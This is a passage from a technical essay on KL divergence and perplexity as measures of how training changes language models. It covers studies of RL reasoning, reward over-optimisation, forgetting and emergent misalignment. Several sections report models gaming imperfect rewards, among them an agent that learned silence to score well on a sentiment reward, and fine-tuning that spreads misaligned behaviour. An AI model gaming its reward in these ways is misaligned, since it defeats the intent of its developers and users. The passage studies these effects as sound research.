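| 0.35 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 130 | 650 |
| 0.23 | 1.26 | 0.01 | 10 | 50 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the entropies come from different problems and the calculation assumes that the base model scored responses at the temperature used to sample them. Every row except the first would put the trained model's responses in the lower part of the base model's range, as in the published result. In the bottom row, a small divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 5,000 tokens. A response with that log-ratio is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely under the trained model as under the base model.

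A fairer test would compare the two models at equal entropy. Yue and colleagues did this elsewhere in the study by raising the trained model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC23 to match the base model's entropy of 0.47. If the base model had scored those responses, the entropy terms would have cancelled, and any remaining difference in average surprisal would have been KL divergence.

Scoring the base model's text with the trained model also solves the problem. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* tracked the perplexity of the base model's solutions under the model being trained, and found that it rose for both correct and incorrect solutions. The text was fixed, so its entropy and length could not change, and the whole increase came from the trained model moving away from its base. During the same training, the trained model's own responses became more predictable under the base, so anyone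 who looked only at those responses would have concluded that the models were staying close together.

*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to make models explore more during training, reused the test and explicitly assumed that newly discovered kinds of reasoning should appear as responses with unusually high base-model perplexity. On two AIME geometry problems, with 64 responses per model, its variants produced more such responses than standard reinforcement learning did. The variants may well have preserved rarer reasoning, but a model with higher entropy would also produce more high-perplexity responses, even if it only varied its wording.

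The assumption can fail in the other direction too. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one step to which the base model gives a probability of one in a billion. Like the wrong digit in the multiplication example, that step barely changes the average. It raises a perplexity of 1.42 to 1.45, which would hardly stand out among 16 responses. Veličković and colleagues found a similar effect when models copied strings of bits, where the log-perplexities of two different sequences drew closer together as the strings grew longer. Most of the paper's results follow from this averaging.

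### What would count as new reasoning

A large KL divergence doesn't prove that a model learned to reason in new ways either. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training removes every failure without changing the relative probabilities of the correct responses. Each correct response becomes 1,000 times as likely, so the KL divergence is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. Raising accuracy on a problem from 8% to 25%, without changing the relative probabilities among correct responses or among incorrect ones, gives a KL divergence of only 0.13 nats.

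These are the smallest divergences that could produce such gains. A real model's divergence also increases because training changes its formatting and wording, and may lead it to use one of several valid methods more often. A divergence of 50 nats is therefore far more than the model needed to favour solutions its base could already find, but the excess might not come from any new mathematics.

Yue and colleagues provide more direct evidence by counting the problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

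Later papers disagree about how far this result holds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) supports it, finding that training consistently lost more correct solutions than it gained across a range of reasoning benchmarks. A net loss can still include gains, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that these are real but masked by the losses in the overall count. It attributes the losses to the many updates, most of those in standard training, that can no longer help a model solve new problems but keep concentrating its probability on fewer solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model.

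The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the model it starts from. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured the share of problems that models solved within 64 attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen2.5-7B only raised this share from 75.4% to 76.0%. In OLMo-3 7B, which had first gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the share rose from 78.4% to 82.8%. The OLMo figures compare the model with its previous training stage, not with its base, and 64 attempts may be too few to show the reversal that Yue and colleagues saw. Still, the OLMo figures count against the idea that reinforcement learning always narrows what a model can solve.

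Ordinary reinforcement learning on these open models seems mostly to favour solutions that the base model finds in a feasible number of attempts. The main evidence for this is the counts of solved problems, and the perplexity test adds little. None of this evidence supports the stronger claim that *all* of a trained model's reasoning was already in its base.

### Changes at a few positions

*Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions position by position, which avoids some of the problems with averages. The SimpleRL version, a larger relative of the model in the perplexity test, barely differed from the base at more than 98% of positions. The figure was 83% for the version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that removes the KL penalty and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens.

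The perplexity test therefore used a model from the family that training had changed less. A DAPO model would have been a harder test of the claim that training adds nothing new.

Some of the agreement between the models comes from how the team measured it, which was to sample with a top-p threshold of 0.7 and compute divergences on the truncated distributions. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.75 and the trained model gives it 0.99, truncation leaves only that token in both distributions, and the divergence is zero. The KL divergence between the full distributions could be 0.24 nats at that position. The truncated figure is right for text sampled with that threshold, but it understates how much the models themselves changed. When the team repeated the measurement on AIME 2025 with estimated full distributions, most positions still showed almost no difference.

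Even where the models clearly disagreed, the trained model rarely favoured a token that had been very unlikely before training. Its first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a base-model probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. This supports Yue and colleagues better than their own perplexity test does, because perplexity averages over the response and can hide an unlikely token. Five per cent can still be several tokens in a long response, and the team acknowledges that these rare promotions may matter for the improvement in reasoning.

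In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the team measured divergence at the same positions across successive DAPO checkpoints. As training progressed, divergence grew fastest at the positions where it was already largest and barely changed at most others.

### Swapping tokens between the models

The team tested whether the few changed positions matter by mixing the two models in a procedure they call cross-sampling. One model writes the response, but the other supplies the token at any position where the divergence between their next-token distributions exceeds a threshold. The first model then continues from the altered text. After a set number of swaps, it finishes the response alone.

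In the forward version, the base model writes the response and the trained model supplies the swapped tokens. In the reverse version, they switch roles. The table shows the average number of tokens changed per response, excluding swaps where both models chose the same token.

| Trained version and test | Base accuracy | With trained model's tokens | Tokens changed | Trained accuracy | With base model's tokens | Tokens changed |
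|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | over 25% | 38 (3.9%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% | 29 (5.0%) |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% | over 14% | 13 (1.5%) | 12.7% | under 4% | 31 (4.7%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | over 44% | 280 (7.8%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5.0% | over 33% | 230 (6.5%) | 32.0% | under 4.5% | 181 (9.9%) |

For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, replacing 38 of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices, in a response of about 1,000 tokens, raised the base model to the trained model's accuracy. Replacing 29 of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices removed the gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain didn't depend on a single token.

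The forward results are more convincing than the reverse ones, since it's hard to raise a model's accuracy by accident. In the reverse experiment, the mixing itself may have caused part of the damage. The mixture did worse on AIME 2025 than the base model alone, which wouldn't happen if swapping tokens only undid the training. The base tokens were mostly plausible and often meant much the same as the ones they replaced, so the trained model may have done poorly at continuing text that differed slightly from its own.

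The forward results don't show that the base model was close to solving the problems unaided, even though it was supplied with only 38 tokens. The program has to consult the trained model at every position to know where to intervene. If the base model gave each of the 38 supplied tokens a probability of 0.2, it would make all 38 choices by itself only about once in $4 \times 10^{26}$ attempts. It could also reach the answer through different tokens, so counting solved problems is the better test of what it can do.

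The swaps also leave many small differences in place. *Sparse but Critical* proves that if the program swaps wherever the token-level KL divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$, the divergence of the mixture from the model supplying the tokens is at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of positions it doesn't swap. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ nats and 900 such positions, the limit is 27 nats. The true figure is probably much lower, since most positions are far below the threshold, but the theorem doesn't rule out a large remainder. The recovered accuracy shows that whatever differences remained had little effect on solving the problems.

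### How an average dilutes a local change

Suppose that at 40 positions in a 1,000-token response, the trained model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence at each of these positions is 1.15 nats. At every other position, the two models assign the same probabilities. The table compares this response with one in which the same total KL divergence is spread evenly across positions, and with a longer response with the same 40 changes.

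| Response | Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Average KL | Positions above 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 changed positions | 1,000 | 46 | 0.046 | 4% |
| Same total spread evenly | 1,000 | 46 | 0.046 | 0% |
| 40 changed positions, longer response | 4,000 | 46 | 0.0115 | 1% |

The first two responses have the same average divergence, 0.046, although the models disagree strongly at a few positions in the first and slightly at every position in the second. In the first response, the divergence is 1.15 at those few positions and zero everywhere else, so the median is zero.

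In the longer response, the average falls by three quarters, although the models make the same choices at the same 40 points. The added tokens might be extra arithmetic, where both models write nearly the same thing. If training lengthens responses in this way, the average KL divergence can fall from one checkpoint to the next without the trained model moving back towards its base. The share of changed positions falls for the same reason. DAPO's responses were also several times longer than SimpleRL's, so comparing the 98% for SimpleRL with the 83% for DAPO understates the difference in the number of changed positions per response.

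The total avoids this dilution, but it doesn't show how much comes from many small differences. A DAPO response of about 3,600 tokens has some 3,000 positions where the models barely differ. If the KL divergence at each were 0.001 nats, these positions would add only 3 nats to the total. At 0.01 nats each, they would add 30, which could be as much as the positions where the models clearly disagree. A low divergence at most positions therefore doesn't prove that a few positions account for most of the total. Showing that would require sorting the positions by KL divergence and adding up the values. The Jensen–Shannon divergences in *Sparse but Critical* can't substitute for this because they never exceed 0.69 nats, however improbable a token was under the base model.

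### Divergence by position

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had earlier measured KL divergence position by position in models trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer written by a modified GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every position in these answers, they computed the KL divergence from the chat model's next-token distribution to the base model's. For both pairs of models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

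These values measure how the chat and base models differ along answers that another model wrote, so adding them up wouldn't give the KL divergence between the two models' own responses. Llama-2-7B-Chat opens 96.1% of its own replies to such instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so it would almost never reach the later positions in the harmful answers.

Qi and colleagues also compared the original Llama-2-7B-Chat with a version fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, measuring the divergence at each position of the fine-tuned model's own responses. After a few update steps, the divergence was again much larger at the early positions. This measurement does fit the chain rule, so the sum of the values, averaged over responses, is a reverse KL divergence, and the individual values show which positions contribute most to it.

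A profile can also show whether an effect became stronger only at the start of a response or throughout it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly ordinary preference training and a staged version each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Total suppression was about three times as large with the staged version. The mean over positions 20 to 100 rose by nearly the same factor, from 3.3 to 9.0, so the increase was not confined to the first few tokens, and the profile kept roughly the same shape.

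A profile's shape depends on how it aligns responses of different lengths. *Sparse but Critical* divides each token's position by the length of the response. The first 5% is 10 tokens in a 200-token response and 200 tokens in a 4,000-token one, so a change in the first 10 tokens is diluted twentyfold in the longer response. Counting tokens from the start, as Qi and colleagues do, aligns the openings of responses but not their endings. It also leaves only long responses at the later positions, as with the entropy curves for instruction-tuned models. To check its result, the Qwen team also averaged divergence by distance from the prompt and from the final answer, and found the same early and late peaks.

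Averaging over responses can still flatten a profile. If each 1,000-token response had its 40 changed positions in random places, the mean would be about 0.046 nats everywhere, as it would be if the models differed slightly at every token. *Sparse but Critical* therefore plots the median and other percentiles alongside the mean, and the wide spread between them shows that the models differ greatly at some positions in the middle of individual responses.

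A profile of surprisal by token position can suggest what training did if the change occurs at a consistent place in the responses. Zhou and Li studied this in Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. There are often several solutions, as when making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, and a program can list them all, including those a trained model no longer writes. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and scored 1,530 valid solutions at an early checkpoint and a late one. Between the two, average surprisal rose by 4.50 nats per token before the first arithmetic operator and by only 0.28 after it. In a separate GRPO run, the increases were 8.08 and 0.71.

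If a solution had two tokens before the operator and eight after, the PPO figures would give a total increase of 11.2 nats, 9 of them in the first two tokens. The overall average of 1.12 nats per token is far from the average in either part. A reader who saw only that number might conclude that the model had become worse at writing these solutions from start to finish.

Zhou and Li tested the alternative explanation, that the model mostly no longer started these types of solution. They supplied only the first number and operator of a chosen type and let the late checkpoint continue. Valid completions of that type rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. For 28 types that the model had found at an earlier checkpoint but never produced in 320 later attempts, the late checkpoint succeeded 53% of the time once it had the opening, compared with 48% for the earlier one. Training had made the model very unlikely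 to start these solutions, but it could still finish them about as well as before.

On six mathematics benchmarks with longer solutions, the change per token was again larger before the first complete calculation than after it, whichever model had written the text. Later text mattered more on these benchmarks, because hundreds of tokens could follow the opening. When Zhou and Li supplied first calculations that only the base model had used, the trained model reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on the harder MATH500.

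## KL divergence as a measure of how far training has moved a model

Researchers also use KL divergence to measure, as a single number, how far training has moved a model from its starting point. Developers who train on an imperfect reward often limit this number so that the model moves far enough to improve, but not so far that it exploits the reward's mistakes. Much of the evidence for this practice goes back to a 2022 experiment at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family.

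### Gold and proxy rewards

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to score responses as people would. It learns from comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses, so it only approximates their preferences. If a developer trains another model to raise these scores for long enough, the scores can keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

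Measuring over-optimisation directly would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. They had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

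They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score first rose with KL divergence from the initial model and later fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and found that two simple curves fitted well:

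$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the gold score peaked at 6 nats, it would return to its starting level at 24 nats, and reaching 24 nats would take about 70 billion samples per prompt. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

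Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small divergences. Because the gold model is a stand-in for people, neither curve includes the further errors that people make when they judge responses.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Raising the average reward by $\Delta$ then requires a KL divergence of at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so a divergence of $K$ nats allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The first nat raises this limit by 1.41 standard deviations, and the tenth raises it by only 0.23.

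Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this model to work out how large the KL budget, $K$, should be. They prove that the gain is also limited by the number of comparisons, $M$, used to train the proxy. The gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 2.3 nats. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

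### Best-of-n and response length

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues did not have to estimate KL divergence from samples, because there is a formula for it:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from assigning each response a rank $u$, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. For a single sample, every rank is equally likely. For the best of n samples, the density at rank $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, so the log-ratio is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$. The average of $\ln u$ over the winning responses is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

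Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats whether the responses are one-line replies or long essays, because the calculation doesn't use the number of tokens. The average per token is therefore much lower for the essays.

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Per token, 50-token responses | Per token, 5,000-token responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.037 | 0.00037 |
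| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.118 | 0.0012 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.200 | 0.0020 |

A reader with only the per-token figures would think that selection had changed the short responses a hundred times as much as the long ones. A fixed per-token limit has the opposite problem, because it allows more total change in longer responses. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 0.5 nats over 50 tokens, which is less than the divergence from best-of-4 sampling, but 50 nats over 5,000 tokens, which is as much as picking the best of about $10^{22}$ responses.

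*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound, and that it overstates the divergence when the same response can appear more than once among the n samples. The toy reference model, which produces responses A and B each half the time, is an extreme case. If the reward favours B, the divergence is at most 0.693 nats, reached when best-of-n always produces B, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

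The formula's error is small if n² times the probability of the most likely response is well below 1, and large once n times the probability of the highest-reward response is well above 1. The same long response is rarely sampled twice, so the formula is usually accurate for long responses. Beirami and colleagues found it already loose at about 20 samples for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

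### Comparing methods at equal KL

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. Best-of-n's divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while that of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues therefore warned against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods had optimised.

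Training can increase KL divergence through changes that have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose a response has 20 places where the reference model is equally likely to use either of two interchangeable wordings, and training makes the model always choose the first. This adds 13.9 nats, more than best-of-60,000 sampling does, without improving the response. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL divergence, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

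Later researchers have kept comparing methods at equal KL, but this makes more sense as a measure of efficiency. Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n comes close to the highest possible win rate (how often its response beats one from the reference model) for a given divergence. The usual formula overstates best-of-n's divergence, so published comparisons that rely on it, if anything, understate how efficient best-of-n is.

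Even this comparison depends on whether KL divergence or the number of samples matters more. An alternative to best-of-n is to keep sampling until a response passes a fixed reward threshold. By the formulas in the same paper, and assuming responses rarely repeat, best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 nats and wins 90.9% of the time. At the same divergence, the threshold method wins 87.7% of the time but needs only about four samples on average. With an average of ten samples, it would win 95% of the time, with a divergence of 2.30 nats.

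The over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested this using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the win rate available at a given divergence, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse. Models with a smaller KL budget also relied more on simple features such as length, so a tight budget doesn't stop a model from learning to favour longer answers and may encourage it.

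In the original experiment, a KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence reached. The penalty therefore had an effect similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Forgetting old tasks

Fine-tuning on a new task often makes a model worse at things it could already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report that KL divergence measured only on the new task predicts how much the model forgets. If this holds, it would be useful, because nobody can test a model on everything it used to know.

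The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and coding. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left old abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them.

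Forward KL divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task, best predicted the damage, and it is a sensible way to look for lost behaviour. It also avoids much of the trouble with length because the base model generates the responses. Their lengths are the same whichever tuned model scores them, so the response total and the pooled average rank the tuned models in the same order.

For the language models, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.71, lower than the 0.96 people usually quote. The 0.96 comes from a toy experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. They attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL divergence and accuracy. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from the course cited earlier, Lambert gives the 0.96 without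 mentioning the toy network.

The evidence for preferring forward KL over reverse KL is weak. In the toy experiment reverse KL reached 0.93, while the best measure of change in the weights reached 0.58. The paper's theorem is also about reverse KL. It shows that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. The two directions evidently moved together in the toy network, but the theorem doesn't explain why forward KL should predict forgetting.

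Changing the training examples gives better evidence that the final distribution matters more than the training method. In the toy experiment, the team worked out which correct labels would move the network least in KL divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. On the chemistry questions, a method that only reinforced the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, so learning from wrong answers did not explain why old abilities were preserved.

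Follow-up evidence also supports training on a model's own outputs, but it tests the KL relationship less directly. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised runs on models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off between new and old tasks. Lambert's lecture also cites *Retaining by Doing* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how training on a model's own outputs reduces forgetting. Reverse KL favours settling on a few kinds of response, which might suggest that reinforcement learning forgets more. Lambert replies that this reasoning assumes the model starts with only one main kind of response. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism, or whether the KL relationship holds for the largest models.

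### The choice of prompts

The measured KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its reference depends on which prompts are used. Suppose the two models behave identically except on one prompt in 10,000, where the divergence is 20 nats. The average over all prompts is 0.002 nats, but a test set of a few hundred prompts would probably miss the exception and give a divergence of zero.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) deliberately used this dependence in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one field makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. An earlier post on the work, *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, describes a chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned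 answers to about 40% of general questions.

Training with a penalty on KL divergence from the original chat model, computed on text from non-medical fields, produced a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Adding good advice from other fields to the training data did not stop the bad behaviour from spreading, even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With less than that, the model barely learned to give bad advice.

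This model's KL divergence on ordinary non-medical prompts would have been small, although it gave dangerous answers to most medical questions. The experiment also limits what *RL's Razor* can claim. Both versions of the model had learned the bad medical advice about equally well, but only one had changed broadly. If training also controls divergence on other prompts, divergence on the new task can't be a general guide to changes elsewhere.

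When Soligo and Turner removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) adds that a KL penalty can keep a model from learning harmless tasks that differ a lot from its normal behavior.

### Small divergences and extreme rewards

Even when measured on the right prompts, a small KL divergence doesn't rule out serious harm. If the reference model produces some disastrous response one time in a million, a fine-tuned model can produce it one time in a hundred with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Producing it every time would require 13.8 nats. A finite divergence does mean that the fine-tuned model can't produce text to which the reference model gives zero probability, but language models give almost every text some probability.

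*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly this can go wrong when the reward has occasional extreme errors. The paper treats the proxy reward as true usefulness plus an error, and examines whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning its probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

Suppose a fine-tuned model exceeds some very high reward $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Those rare responses add at least 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly $10/t$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the rare responses. If the reference model's reward distribution has a heavy tail, the log-ratio grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls towards zero as $t$ rises, whereas with an exponential tail the log-ratio grows in proportion to $t$ and the divergence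 stays near 10 nats.

| Chance of a reward above $t$ under the reference | KL cost at $t$ = 1,000 | KL cost at $t$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | 0.08 nats | 0.00015 nats |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the reward has a heavy tail, some policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the extreme rewards come from errors, that policy's responses will be no more useful than the reference model's. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if usefulness and error are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy more and more useful, provided usefulness has no upper limit.

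Their experiments are reassuring about the reward models they tested. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama-7B-chat with the larger one. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and doing so would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

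The theorem proves that bad low-KL policies exist, but not that training will find them. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, also rules out the unlimited version of the problem. The argument is useful mainly because it separates two explanations for why reward models have worked as well as they have. A KL penalty can't be the whole explanation, because it would not help if the errors had heavy tails.

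### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which applies even without extreme rewards. Staying close to a base model may not keep a fine-tuned model close to what people would do, even though the base model is trained to imitate people. That training limits only the KL divergence from people to the model, which is low as long as the model assigns high probability to what people write. It puts no comparable limit on the model doing things that people never would.

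Suppose people never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence from people to the imitator is 0.01 nats. If a fine-tuned model raises the action's probability to 10%, its divergence from the imitator can be only 0.14 nats, but its divergence from people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that weights every possible computer program by its simplicity. In a situation unlike any in its data, the imitator still assigns some probability to people starting to follow a simple new rule. If the rule takes 30 extra bits to specify, that probability is about $2^{-30}$, so a fine-tuned model can switch to the rule while adding only about 21 nats of KL divergence. This increase happens once, however long the model then follows the rule. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple situations that have never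 occurred before keep turning up.

To look for the same effect in a real model, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, played the student and also served as the reference model. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded, and it had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the sentiment classifier scored this as neutral, which was a fairly good and dependable reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, the base model also assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing it added little divergence. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which let it fit in more empty turns and collect more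 rewards.

A KL limit of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

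Longer conversations showed most clearly how per-token averages can mislead. With the total KL budget held fixed, lengthening the conversation lowered the KL divergence per token but did not make the model behave more normally. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total KL divergence. This advice seems right for any change that a model can make once and then maintain with little further KL divergence.

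The only harm here was rudeness, and the models were too weak to test the full theorem. As a remedy, the paper proposes an imitator that never gives an action more probability than people would, and asks for help when unsure. With high probability, a small divergence from that imitator would guarantee a small divergence from people. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

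### Reading the KL curve during training

Most developers who plot KL divergence want a warning that something has gone wrong. Lambert says that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, but a rising curve is normal. The lecture shows a run in which OLMo-2-7B was trained with GRPO directly from its base version, with no KL penalty. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, a shape Lambert calls healthy.

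When training includes a KL penalty, KL divergence can also fall during a run. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that it usually fell in the second half of its PPO runs. The paper attributes this to the model having already gained most of the available reward, so the penalty could pull it back towards its starting point. But a per-token average can also fall simply because responses have become longer.

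This is a good reason to plot several measures together, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) did with KL divergence, perplexity and response length. Response length shows whether the average changed because its denominator did. KL divergence can rise both when a model learns new behaviour and when it collapses onto a few outputs, and perplexity on the model's own responses helps to distinguish the two.

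The same paper reports large improvements in response quality at almost zero KL divergence from the original model. This fits the point about small, well-aimed changes, but if "almost zero" is a per-token average, the total over a full response could still be several nats.

Some early systems used the measured KL divergence to adjust the penalty automatically. In the controller that Lambert describes, the developer sets a target KL divergence, and the program raises the penalty by up to 2% per update when the measured value is too high and lowers it by up to 2% when it is too low. This lets runs with different random seeds end at similar divergences. However, if the program compares a per-token average with a target meant for response totals, it can cut the penalty to 13% of its original strength in 100 updates.

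By 2026 many developers had stopped penalising divergence from the starting model. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, among those trained without such a penalty. Ivison, Lambert and colleagues tried a small one in their work on TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they left it out. Automatic checks of answers are harder to over-optimise than reward models. Long runs with many tool calls more often fail because the program that generates responses and the one that trains on them assign different probabilities to the same text. Developers of such systems now mostly monitor the divergence between the two programs' probabilities.

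## Training losses that sum or average over a response

In most cases so far, researchers chose between a total and an average after the model had written its responses. Developers make the same choice when they design a training loss, and it can change how long the trained model's responses become. Per-token measurements of that model then divide by a different number of tokens. The choice has caused problems in preference training, where the original loss uses totals, and in reinforcement learning with GRPO, where the original loss uses averages.

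### DPO compares totals

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a shortcut past the older method, in which developers train a reward model and then maximise its score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. For any reward $r$, the model that does this best is

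$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, q(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $q$ is the reference and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. It uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio as an "implicit reward" and minimises

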